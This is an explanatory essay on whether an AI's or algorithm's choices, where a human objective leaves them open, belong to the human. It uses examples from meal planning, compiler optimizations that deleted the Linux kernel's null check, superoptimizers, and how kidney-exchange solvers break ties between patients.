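# Whether an AI's search toward a human's objective counts as the human's own optimization

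## What the question asks and the two main answers

When a person gives a machine a goal and the machine searches for a way to meet it, people disagree about whose work the result is. Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant for a week of dinners for four, costing under $120, with no peanuts and nothing that takes longer than 40 minutes to cook. The assistant returns seven recipes and a shopping list. The plan also fixes things the parent didn't specify, such as how much meat the family will eat, whether Tuesday's dinner comes back on Thursday as leftovers, and which shop gets the money. The question is whether the parent planned these dinners, using the assistant as an instrument, or whether the assistant planned part of them.

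The *objective* is the goal the person states, such as a score to maximize, a set of constraints, an instruction or a prompt. A *search* is any process that produces or compares candidate solutions and returns one that meets the objective well. It can be an exact algorithm, a language model, or a cook looking through a recipe book. The *principal* is the person on whose behalf the search runs. The *acceptable set* is all the solutions that meet the objective equally well, here every seven-dinner plan that is cheap, quick and free of peanuts.

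An *unspecified choice* is a feature of the result that the search settles because the objective does not. Most of these choices are trivial. *Underspecification* occurs when an objective's acceptable set contains solutions that differ in ways someone cares about. For example, whether a meal contains meat matters if one of the children has just stopped eating it. Nearly every search method has an *inductive bias*, a built-in or learned tendency to return some acceptable solutions and not others. An assistant that learned to cook from websites full of chicken recipes will tend to propose chicken.

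### What optimization means

Computer scientists usually describe an optimization algorithm as a program that takes an objective function and a region to search, and outputs the best point it can find. On this description, the program does the optimizing and the person is outside it. Alex Flint draws the boundary differently in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defining an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points (the "basin of attraction"), and that keeps doing so when disturbed.

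Flint's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It repeatedly steps downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum where x² = 2. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the current estimate while the program runs, the program corrects the change over its next steps and still arrives at the same number. A larger example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks out a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning.

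The definition applies regardless of which parts of the system are people or which part gives the orders. The parent and the assistant together count as one optimizing system because they move toward a week of acceptable dinners and recover from disturbances. If the shop runs out of lentils, the assistant substitutes beans, and if the assistant mistakenly proposes satay, the parent rejects it.

Counting the person and machine together helps neither side much, because it shows that the optimization can be joint but not how to divide it. Flint holds that the question of which component "is doing the optimization" often has no answer, and discusses an example from Daniel Filan in which a person without a liver would earn no money, yet it seems absurd to call the liver an optimizer of income. Two of Flint's measures are relevant to the division. *Retargetability* is the extent to which a tiny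 change gives the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball roll anywhere except the valley floor. *Duality* is the extent to which the part that optimizes can be separated from the part it works on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it carries, while a tree can't be divided this way.

In a critical review that appears with *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy points out that the definition restates what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor. She adds that it leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer toward its goal in many environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This omission matters here because a learned search brings much to the task that the person stating the objective never supplied. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, reports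 that the field still has no accepted formal definition.

### Counting what the objective leaves open

One rough way to divide the work is to count bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring an outcome by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good. His method divides the number of all possible outcomes by the number that are at least as good, then takes the base-two logarithm, so each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the result is two bits.

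Suppose an engineer asks for a bracket, and 2^10 (1,024) of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible designs meet the objective. The objective narrows the options by a factor of 1,024, which is ten halvings, so it determines ten bits of the choice. The search determines the other ten bits by selecting one of the remaining 1,024 designs.

"Settles" here means fixing which design comes out, not doing the labor, since the machine also does all the work of finding an acceptable design. On Yudkowsky's measure, the second ten bits are not optimization, because the 1,024 acceptable designs rank equally and hitting any of them scores ten bits, not twenty. This supports the view that the optimization belongs to the engineer, but how strongly depends on the search's inductive bias. If the search picks at random from the acceptable designs, the extra ten bits are noise. If it favors designs that use the least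 metal, those bits form a pattern that the engineer never asked for and that will appear in every bracket the machine designs.

The count also cannot show which choices matter. If each design is described by twenty yes-or-no features and the objective fixes ten, nine of the others might concern paint and the position of the maker's stamp, while the tenth determines whether the bracket snaps in a frost. Each of them is one bit. Yudkowsky's own example is a switch that decides whether the world survives. Setting it correctly is a one-bit operation. The photon of waste heat it gives off also carries away one bit of entropy, but nobody cares about the photon. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post, makes the related objection that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is.

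Even the proportions depend on how the designs are described. Adding ten features of paintwork to the description expands the space to 2^30 designs and the acceptable set to 2^20. This raises the search's share from half to two-thirds, though nothing about the brackets has changed.

### The capability view

On the *capability view*, the objective sets the direction and the search only carries it out, so the optimization is the person's own. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned from play, gave the classic statement of this view in the journal *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that, barring an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the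 programmer's rules.

A stronger modern version does without the claim about rules. Eric Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, describes AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and direct, and argues that treating it as a creature imports expectations from biology. Evolution selected organisms for survival. Developers select AI systems for performing tasks, and the default result is what Drexler calls responsive agency: the system applies intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. For large undertakings Drexler would have models draft alternative plans, which remain mere information until people choose among them. (Whether that arrangement holds up is the subject of the tool AI debate.)

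The capability view has two good replies about unspecified choices. First, the search can fill a gap in the instructions without serving a rival aim. An assistant that picks chicken for a meal plan isn't doing so to benefit the poultry industry. Second, a principal who dislikes the choice can ask for another plan and get it in seconds, which makes the choice look more like a draft than a decision. Both replies are weaker when the principal never notices the choice, or when the first result takes effect before anyone has read it.

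Drexler thinks the results can still be harmful, and argues that social media algorithms selected to maximize engagement cause addiction and polarization by "successfully optimizing for metrics we chose". If the optimization belongs to the people who set the metric, as the capability view holds, then so does the damage.

### The gap-filling view

The *gap-filling view* holds that the search itself makes choices that the person left unspecified, so the optimization is not wholly the person's. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), to which Samuel was replying, attacked the maxim that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in. Between games, the checkers programs of the time reviewed the record of past play and changed the weight they gave to each factor. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded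 that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them. He thought that the power to intervene was not enough by itself, because people who cannot follow what a machine is doing do not know when to stop it. In his example, a factory owner sets the plant to maximum productivity and may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

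Samuel could answer that the learning rule came from the programmer too. In 1960 that was a fairly good answer, because the person with the goal had often written the search. Today that person and the people who wrote the search are usually strangers. The parent did not train the assistant, and its tendency to choose chicken came from its training data and from decisions at the company that built it. An unspecified choice can therefore be traced to a human who is not the principal.

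Much of the literature on incomplete objectives concerns a slightly different danger. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed that when an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This usually happens because getting more of what the objective counts means giving up something it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled this in a world of limited resources, where the principal cares about L attributes and the objective covers only J of them. They identified conditions under which optimizing any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the principal arbitrarily worse off. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* qualifies Russell's rule by arguing that pushing a counted variable to an unusual level probably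 moves the others too, but bringing it to a merely plausible level might not.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a lower bound on how much information an objective must contain to be safe. In their model, a very capable agent knows its environment and picks the policy that scores best on a proxy for the designer's true preferences. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about those preferences. In typical cases, D scales with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, of being achieved by a capable agent aiming at it, and p is the highest of these averages. When p is tiny, any one safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective must also describe many fallbacks. For an agent that maintains a company's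 software, they suggest the objective would need terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions, because serious damage takes competence. The bound makes the strong assumption that nothing about the value of one outcome can be inferred from the value of another. A second theorem relaxes this only by allowing such inferences within clusters of similar outcomes. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so the real requirement may be much smaller.

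These results show that principals can get what they asked for and hate it. They give weaker support to the claim that the *search* made the choice. If the objective drives a neglected variable to an extreme, every competent search will drive it there, and a defender of the capability view can say that the person chose a bad objective. The gap-filling view has stronger support within the acceptable set, where the objective ranks the candidates equally and something else has to pick one.

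### Senses of "one's own"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "own", which covers several relations that don't always occur together. The parent *caused* the whole dinner plan, including the chicken, because there would be no plan without their request. This is a weak relation, since the parent's liver also caused the plan by keeping the parent alive to ask for it. *Control* is stronger. The parent controls a feature of the plan if different wishes would have changed that feature to match. That is true of the peanuts and, so far, not of the chicken. A person *endorses* a result, or a particular choice within it, when they accept it knowing what it is, and they can do this afterwards. A parent who reads the plan and likes the chicken endorses a choice they did not control. A parent who orders the groceries without reading the plan has accepted it but endorsed very little of it.

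To be *answerable* for a result is to owe other people an explanation of it, and perhaps amends. *Credit* is praise for having brought it about. One might expect a person to have both or neither, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that minor wrongs can reasonably earn blame while minimally decent behavior often seems too little for praise. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), which John Danaher wrote with several colleagues, carries the point over to machine-made work. Recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, even without intent, whereas credit requires something like effort or talent. So a person who types one line and receives a fine essay may deserve little praise for it, and a person who types one line and publishes the libel that comes back may deserve plenty of blame. (Copyright law faces a neighboring problem with images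 that people make by prompting.)

Ordinary judgments partly follow this pattern. In an experiment by Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues (2024), 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore judged people who had produced helpful or harmful text without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalized model trained further on the user's own unaided writing. Participants generally gave users more credit for good output from the personalized model than from the standard one. For harmful output, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. In this report's terms, personalizing changes the inductive bias of the search so that it fills gaps more as the user would, and people seem to treat that as a reason to give the user more credit but about the same blame.

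### Two questions to ask of any case

Two substitutions help to distinguish what the human determined from what the AI determined. We can change the objective while keeping the same search, or replace the search while keeping the same objective, and see how the result changes. The first substitution is close to Flint's retargetability. The second presupposes some duality, since a search can be replaced only if it can be separated from the rest of the system.

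If the parent drops the ban on peanuts, satay may reappear. If a different assistant handles the original request, there will still be no peanuts and the bill will still be under $120, but chickpeas may replace the chicken. A new search for the bracket may produce a different design, but always one of the 1,024 acceptable ones. The capability view fits features that follow the objective whichever search is used. A feature that changes with the search while the objective stays the same is an unspecified choice.

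For the second question, the replacement must meet the objective as well as the original did, or the swap shows only that a poor search gives poor results. Even if the swap changes nothing, the objective may not have required that result. Two assistants that learned from similar recipes may both choose chicken, which makes it look as if the parent's request required chicken. To find out whether it did, one has to check whether the acceptable set contains a plan without chicken, and it contains many.

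## Calculators and compilers

The usual comparison for the capability view is a calculator. Someone who types 17 × 24 gets 408, and nobody thinks the calculator chose that answer. Typing 17 × 25 instead changes the answer to 425, but using another calculator for 17 × 24, or asking a friend to work it out by hand, still gives 408. The acceptable set has one member, so the answer doesn't depend on who or what does the search.

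Even a calculator's answer depends on an agreement about what the keys mean. A cheap four-function calculator usually gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 because it carries out the operations in the order entered, while a scientific one multiplies first and gives 14. Both work as designed, since the keystrokes have two readings and each manufacturer picked one. The readings agree for most sums, which is why the calculator seems such a clear case. A compiler follows far more conventions, and they leave far more undecided.

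### What a compiler settles

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, into the machine code that a processor runs. Its objective is to produce machine code that does what the source code specifies and, usually, runs fast. Many different machine-code programs meet that objective.

Registers are the few storage slots inside the processor, and the compiler has to decide which variable goes in which register at each moment. A standard method is to draw a graph with a node for every variable and a line between any two variables whose values the program needs at the same time. The compiler then colors the nodes so that no line joins two of the same color, with each color standing for a register. Where two registers are interchangeable, swapping their colors gives another valid answer, so the choice between them has to come from something other than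 the source code. The compiler also chooses an order for instructions that don't depend on each other.

Users normally never notice any of this, but they can notice the order in which a program calls the functions in f() + g(). C leaves that order unspecified, so the compiler may call either function first. If f prints A and g prints B, the same source code may print AB with one compiler and BA with another, and both outputs are correct.

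### The CompCert theorem

*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof of the limits on such choices. CompCert translates a large subset of C into machine code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. A proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof) has verified the main part of the translation, but not the parser at the start or the assembler at the end.

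To state what the proof establishes, Leroy writes S ⇓ B when the source program S can run with behavior B, and C ⇓ B when the compiled code C can. A behavior records all of a run's input and output, and whether the run finishes, goes on forever, or "goes wrong", for instance by reading past the end of an array.

The obvious demand is that S and C have exactly the same behaviors:

∀B, S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

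Leroy rejects this as too strong. The source f() + g() allows both AB and BA, so compiled code that always prints AB has fewer behaviors than its source, and that's no error. An optimizing compiler may also drop a division by zero whose result the program never uses, in which case C runs smoothly where S would have gone wrong. The usable version is weaker:

S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

"S safe" means that no possible behavior of S goes wrong. In words, if the source program contains no undefined behavior, the compiled code can do only what the source allows. So if an engineer proves that no allowed behavior of a safe program opens a valve while the pump is running, the compiled code never does so either. The same holds for any other requirement on behavior that she proves of the source.

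CompCert goes further than the theorem requires. Its version of C fixes the order of evaluation, so each program has only one behavior for given inputs and the AB/BA question does not arise.

This is the strongest form of the capability view. The compiler still makes thousands of choices, but only where the programmer has agreed to accept any of the options. A programmer who cares whether f runs before g can put the calls on separate lines, and every correct compiler will preserve that order.

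However, she has agreed to a particular list of things that count as behavior, and running time isn't on it. That matters to someone writing a password check, because an attacker can sometimes learn about a password from how long the program takes to reject a guess. The larger problem is that the theorem requires nothing of C when S isn't safe.

### A missing check in the Linux kernel

The C standard leaves hundreds of cases undefined. Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, give two historical reasons. Processors handled corner cases differently, such as a sum too large for its storage, and the language's designers did not want to require extra instructions on some of them. Other errors, like reading outside an array, took too much computation to detect. Compiler developers later found that these gaps also helped with optimization.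 Because a correct program never performs an undefined operation, an optimizer can assume that none occurs and simplify the code accordingly.

In 2009 this produced a security hole in Linux, catalogued as CVE-2009-1897. The code concerned a virtual network device called tun. In C, a pointer holds the address of something in memory, and a null pointer, normally address zero, means "nothing there". The kernel contained these lines, in this order:

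```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line follows the pointer tun and reads a field called sk. The other two check whether tun is null and, if so, return an error. The programmer had put the check one line too late. The compiler, gcc, then optimized the code in these steps:

1. The first line reads through tun, and reading through a null pointer is undefined.
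2. If tun is null, any behavior is therefore acceptable, so only the case where tun is not null needs correct code.
3. In that case the test "is tun null?" always comes out false.
4. A test that is always false does nothing, so gcc deletes it together with the error return.

On an ordinary run, deleting the check made no difference, because reading from address zero crashed the process first. But an attacker could put his own data at address zero. The read then succeeded, and without the check to stop him, the kernel went on to use his data. NIST's *CVE-2009-1897 Detail* (2009) lists the flaw as letting local users gain privileges in kernels 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 when compiled without a gcc option that keeps null checks.

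The programmer can change the objective by moving the check above the read, and every correct compiler must then keep the check. Changing the search also restores the check without altering the source. The gcc option does this, and a different compiler can too. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) reports that gcc 4.8.1 deleted a check of this pattern at its second optimization level, while another compiler, clang 3.3, kept it at every level. Both results are valid under the C standard. The deletion was an extreme case of an unspecified choice, because when tun is null every possible behavior is acceptable and the source code narrows the possibilities by zero bits.

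### How much code compilers discard

Wang and colleagues wanted to find such code before attackers did. They imagined a dialect of C, called C⋆, in which the operations that C leaves undefined have the meanings programmers tend to expect. For example, an oversized sum wraps around to a negative number, and a null pointer is address zero. Code is *unstable* if a compiler may change it under the rules of C in a way that the rules of C⋆ would forbid.

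Their checker, Stack, runs an optimizer over a program twice. On the first pass, the optimizer removes only code that no input can reach. On the second, it may also assume that no undefined operation occurs. Stack reports any code that is removed only on the second pass. Let R(x) be true when input x reaches a given piece of code, and let Δ(x) be true when x triggers nothing undefined. The code is unstable if some x satisfies R(x) but none satisfies R(x) ∧ Δ(x). For the error return in the kernel, R is "tun is null" and Δ includes "tun is not null", so no input satisfies both and Stack flags the line. Stack thus automates the substitution of one search for another. The source stays the same and the two passes differ in a single assumption, so any difference in their output is due to that assumption.

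The group also gave 12 well-known compilers six typical safety checks that depend on undefined behavior. Every compiler removed at least one. Compilers also removed more checks over time. The 2001 release of gcc removed one of the six, and the 2013 release removed five. A program can therefore lose a safety check when someone upgrades the compiler, even if the source code stays the same.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, Stack found 160 previously unknown bugs that developers confirmed and fixed, 32 of them in the Linux kernel. In one program, a function for printing numbers would have printed minus signs forever when given the most negative integer, because gcc had simplified away the test for that case. Across the Debian Linux archive, 3,471 of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code had at least one unstable fragment. Some of these fragments are harmless redundant checks, though in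 the two programs where the researchers reviewed every report, only 4 of 79 were. Stack also misses some cases, partly because it examines one function at a time. It caught seven of ten known examples from real systems.

### Who made the choice

Programmers and compiler writers had been arguing about this for years. In January 2007 a user complained to the gcc project that the compiler had deleted a check of the form x + 100 > x (felix-gcc, 2007, *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*). The user reported discovering this when a check meant to keep attackers out stopped working. On most processors an oversized sum wraps around to a negative number, so the comparison fails and the program catches the overflow. But the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, and gcc treated the comparison as always true.

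In the same bug thread, pinskia (2007) replied from the gcc side that the code was at fault. He said that the user, felix-gcc, had written in a different language, C plus wrapping overflow, and that gcc is a compiler for C. He marked the report "WONTFIX". felix-gcc reopened it, saying that he hadn't written the broken code himself and that the developers' duty was "not just to implement the C standard" but also to avoid breaking the programs that depend on them. He noted that earlier changes of this sort had been opt-in. Another participant, ian (2007), explained that "undefined" is a stronger word than the user supposed. If the standard had called overflow "implementation-defined", gcc would have kept the check.

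The kernel flaw set off the same dispute. Zdrnja (2009), in *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability*, wrote that the compiler had introduced a vulnerability that did not exist in the source, and readers replied in the comments that the source was plainly faulty. The dispute also involves the committee that writes the C standard. *undefined behavior and the purpose of c*, a 2018 essay, traces compiler writers' freedom in handling undefined behavior to the standard's 1999 revision, which moved a sentence about the permitted range of behaviors into a non-binding note. Chris Lattner, the architect of clang, calls the situation "depressing and faintly terrifying" and recommends moving to newer languages, in remarks quoted in *C Standard Undefined Behavior Versus Wittgenstein* (2018).

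The compiler writers' best argument is that programmers ask for speed. Most of the deletions happen at the optimization level that developers normally use for released software, so one could say that fast code was part of the objective and the deletions served it. The strength of this argument depends on how much faster the deletions make programs. Popescu and Lopes measured this by modifying LLVM, the compiler framework behind clang, so they could switch off 18 separate uses of undefined behavior. They ran 24 programs on three kinds of processor and found that the overall gains were minimal. Some programs slowed down noticeably, one by 13%, but optimizing across the whole program at once recovered that loss. They analyzed 12 large changes in detail, and only two, of 4% and 3%, were slowdowns that ordinary compiler techniques could not repair.

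The standard didn't require the deletions, either. Wang and colleagues point out that a compiler could comply with it and still turn x + 100 < x into an efficient overflow test, using a flag that many processors set anyway.

The compiler writers are right that the source permitted the deletion, and the kernel programmer is answerable for checking a pointer after using it, but that doesn't mean he chose to have the check removed. Permission amounts to endorsement only if the person knows roughly what he is permitting, and there is good evidence that experienced programmers often don't. When Wang and colleagues showed the Postgres database developers how a faulty overflow check let a user crash the server, the developers rejected the proposed patch and wrote their own. Stack flagged the new check as unstable too. No compiler in the study was removing it yet, but a later one might. The decision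 to discard such code belongs mainly to the people who wrote the optimizers, within limits set by a committee.

### Superoptimizers, tests and proofs

Ordinary compilers improve code by applying known tricks, whereas a superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest program that computes the same thing. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes the first one, which searched by brute force. It took a short piece of machine code as input and generated every possible program of one instruction, then of two, and so on, until one matched the original.

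One program the superoptimizer found computes the sign of a number, returning −1, 0 or 1. A standard compiler used nine instructions for this, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer's program uses four, with no comparisons or jumps. It relies on the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor stores the overflow from its last sum.

| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
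|---|---|---|---|
| Double x, which pushes its sign bit into the carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 0 |
| Set the result to minus the carry | result −1 | result 0 | result 0 |
| Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry unless x was zero | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Double the result and add the carry | result −1 | result 0 | result 1 |

Hardly anyone would have thought of this, yet it gives little support to the gap-filling view. The person asked for the shortest program with a given function, and four instructions is the minimum on that processor. Any search that met the objective would have returned something equally short and equally strange. Wiener took the checkers program's ability to beat its programmer as a sign that control had slipped, but a result can be surprising and still follow entirely from the objective. The search settles something only if several four-instruction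 programs exist, and then the order in which it tries instructions decides which one comes out. (Ties matter more when the candidates are kidney transplants.)

All this assumes that the short program computes the same function. Massalin's first version checked this by expressing each program's output as a logical formula and comparing the formulas, which amounts to a proof. It checked about 40 programs a second and could not get beyond three instructions. The later version ran each program on a few chosen inputs, tested 50,000 programs a second, and reached a dozen instructions. For the sign function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin inspected the programs that passed by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one. Cox (2008), in his own *Superoptimizer*, likewise notes that sequences that pass are usually correct but not guaranteed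 to be.

Those tests cover 2,049 of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, or one in two million. A program that looked only at the lowest 16 bits of the number would pass them all but report that 40,000 is negative. Searching for the shortest program makes this kind of error more likely, because the search will return a wrong program first if it passes the tests and is shorter than every correct one. When passing the tests replaces equivalence as the objective, any program that gives the right answers on the tested inputs becomes acceptable. People who accept AI-written code because it passes their tests take the same risk.

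A proof of equivalence covers every input, including those nobody tested. It also removes the need to trust the search. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler becomes as reliable as a verified one if a checker that has been proven correct examines each translation and rejects any it cannot confirm. CompCert handles the reordering of instructions this way. With such a checker, the compiler can use any search method, and replacing that method will not change what a safe program does.

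But a proof covers only the kind of equivalence it states. Under Leroy's theorem, the Linux kernel with its null check deleted counts as a correct translation, because the source was already unsafe: it could read through a null pointer. A test that placed data at address zero and called the function with a null pointer would have caught the missing check.

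## Kidney exchange and solvers that accept any best solution

A test or a proof can only check a result against what someone asked for. In *declarative programming*, most of the programmer's job is to describe the result she wants, and the machine works out the steps. For example, the user of a *constraint solver* lists conditions, such as "no teacher has two classes at the same time", and the solver looks for a timetable that meets them all. Any timetable that does so is correct by definition, even if a teacher has reason to complain about getting five early mornings in a row.

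Most database queries are declarative too. Suppose a librarian asks for every book due back today without saying how to sort them. *Sorting Rows*, a manual page for the popular database system PostgreSQL, says the results will come back in an "unspecified order", which depends on such things as how the data is stored on disk. Modern SQL's *Order by Has Come a Long Way* (2026) likewise notes that database engines may work in any way that gives the right result. The librarian gets the same books in any order, so she loses nothing by leaving the order to the database.

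But if she asks for only ten rows because she has time to phone ten borrowers, the order determines who gets a reminder and who gets a fine. That order is arbitrary. Nothing about the borrowers justifies it, yet the same query on the same data may put the same ten people at the top every time. An older edition of the PostgreSQL manual said that unsorted rows come back in "random order", which wrongly suggests that every borrower has a fair chance of a call.

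### Demonic and angelic choice

Computer scientists have two ways of reasoning about a choice that a specification leaves open. Under *demonic nondeterminism*, the person who wrote the specification must be content with any permitted outcome. *Calculating modules in contextual logic program refinement* writes S ⊓ T for a demonic choice between two programs and gives these laws:

S ⊓ T ⊑ S

S ⊓ T ⊑ T

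The symbol ⊑ means that the program on the right correctly implements the specification on the left. Someone who specifies "S or T" therefore can't object to getting T. The name reminds the specifier, without implying malice, to plan as if an enemy were choosing, because then no permitted choice can hurt her.

Under *angelic nondeterminism*, the specifier assumes that the choice will go her way. *Implementing angelic nondeterminism* describes this as assuming that an agent who wants to reach the goal will make the choices intelligently. Ribeiro's *Angelic Processes* (2014) traces the idea to automata theory, where a machine can achieve it by backtracking, which means trying one option and, at a dead end, going back to try another.

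*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) distinguishes angelic from demonic choice by the inputs for which each yields a result. Suppose one routine works on positive numbers and another on even numbers. An angelic choice between them gives an answer for any number that is positive or even, while a demonic choice guarantees an answer only for numbers that are both.

A constraint solver is angelic about the conditions the user wrote down, since it will find a timetable that meets them if one exists and it has enough time. It is demonic about everything else, since the timetable may violate any condition the user left out. A person who has seen a solver satisfy forty awkward conditions may mistakenly expect the timetable to respect another that she never typed.

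### One swap, two candidates

More than 90,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney in 2025, and most people who need one from a deceased donor wait three to five years (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, 2026). Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but isn't a medical match. Kidney exchange programs let these patient-donor pairs trade. In the simplest swap, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three pairs can also trade in a ring, and a donor without a paired patient can start a chain.

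The usual objective is to carry out as many transplants as possible. Suppose pair A can swap with pair B or with pair C, but B and C can't swap with each other. Either swap gives two transplants and leaves one patient without a kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues use an example of this form in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) and note that the outcome "depends on details of the solver".

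Those details are worth going through. Exchange software usually states the problem as an *integer program*, which has a score to maximize, a set of conditions, and variables that must be whole numbers. Let x₁ be 1 if A swaps with B and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for A and C. The program is:

maximize 2x₁ + 2x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1

The condition says that pair A can take part in only one swap. A textbook solver would then go through these steps:

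1. It temporarily allows fractions, because the problem is much easier without the whole-number rule. Any split, such as half of each swap, now scores 2.
2. It starts with both variables at zero and looks for one to increase. Each adds 2 to the score, so they tie. A common rule is to take whichever comes first in the list, here x₁.
3. It raises x₁ to 1. The score is now 2 and no further change improves it, so the solver stops. Both variables are whole numbers, so this is a valid answer to the original problem.

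B's patient gets the kidney because someone listed B's swap first. If C's swap had come first, C's patient would have received it.

In larger pools, the relaxed problem often has a fractional answer. For instance, if there are three pairs and any two can swap, half of each swap scores 3, although the real maximum is 2. The solver then *branches* by solving one version with a particular swap forced in and another with it forced out, dividing those further if necessary. It keeps the best whole-number plan found so far and abandons any branch that cannot beat it, including one that could only tie, so it normally returns the first optimal plan it reaches.

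### Why the pick is not random

These accidents don't always average out. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*. A school has three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. Four plans fill all three places: the twins with any one of the other applicants, or the three others without the twins. Gurobi and CPLEX, two leading commercial solvers, always returned the plan without the twins on their default settings, whatever order the variables came in. The researchers could see no clear reason for it.

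| Plan | Gurobi and CPLEX | Equal chance for each plan | Equal chance for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins and Ana | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Twins and Ben | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Twins and Cal | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Ana, Ben and Cal | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| *Twins' chance of a place* | 0% | 75% | 60% |
| *Each other child's chance* | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The school's objective doesn't rule the twins out, since three of the four best plans include them. But a school that replaced one solver with the other would see no change and might wrongly conclude that it does.

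Solvers have a random seed, a setting that is supposed to vary their internal choices. *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, by Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, reports that changing the seed gave the same kidney exchange plans as before. But *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) reports that the same script with the same seed gave different optimal rankings on a computing cluster and on a local machine. So a repeatable result can still depend on the computer used.

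How much this matters depends on how many patients are in the position of B and C. Demeulemeester and colleagues give a way to count them. Their method solves the problem once, then solves it again for each patient with the opposite result forced for that patient. If the total number of transplants falls, the objective determined the patient's original result; if the total stays the same, the solver did. For n patients, this takes at most n + 1 runs. In simulated pools of 70 pairs, an average of 29.5 pairs were in some of the best plans but not all. The objective alone determined the result for the other 40 or so.

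Farnadi and colleagues counted the tied best plans in 600 simulated pools of 20 to 70 pairs, based on American and Canadian data. Many of these plans treat the same patients and differ only in who gives to whom. Even with such plans counted as one, the largest pools had an average of 2,750 best plans in the Canadian data and 10,953 in the American data. Secondary criteria that real programs commonly use, such as a preference for more and smaller rings, reduced the ties but still left thousands of plans.

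### Breaking ties with people's values

One remedy is to put more into the objective. Freedman and colleagues did this by asking members of the public which patients should come first. They asked 100 people recruited online to name characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age was the most common answer, with 80 mentions in favor of considering it and 10 against, though the question had used age as an example. Health-related behavior and general health followed.

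The researchers then turned these into three contrasts: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. These combine into eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, a new group of 289 people chose who should get a single kidney. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94% of that profile's comparisons and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%.

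A statistical model converted the choices into a score for each profile. The scores ran from 1 down to about 0.003, and the software used them only to break ties. The software first found the maximum number of transplants, Q. It then solved the problem again, maximizing the total profile score among plans that included at least Q patients. If B's patient is 30, C's is 70 and they are otherwise alike, every correct solver now picks B.

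In 20 simulations of five years each, both the ordinary software and the new version matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary version matched every profile at about the same rate, while the new one matched the most favored profile nearly twice as often as the least favored. Most of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the others usually found a match anyway. The objective of maximizing transplants therefore left open a choice that could nearly double one group's chances relative to another's without visibly reducing the number of transplants.

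The size of the scores hardly mattered. When the researchers tried scores that ran only from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the matches barely changed. A committee that sets such scores could therefore create a stronger preference than it intends. If it gave older patients 0.995 to express a very slight preference for the young, an older patient would lose every straight tie with a younger one.

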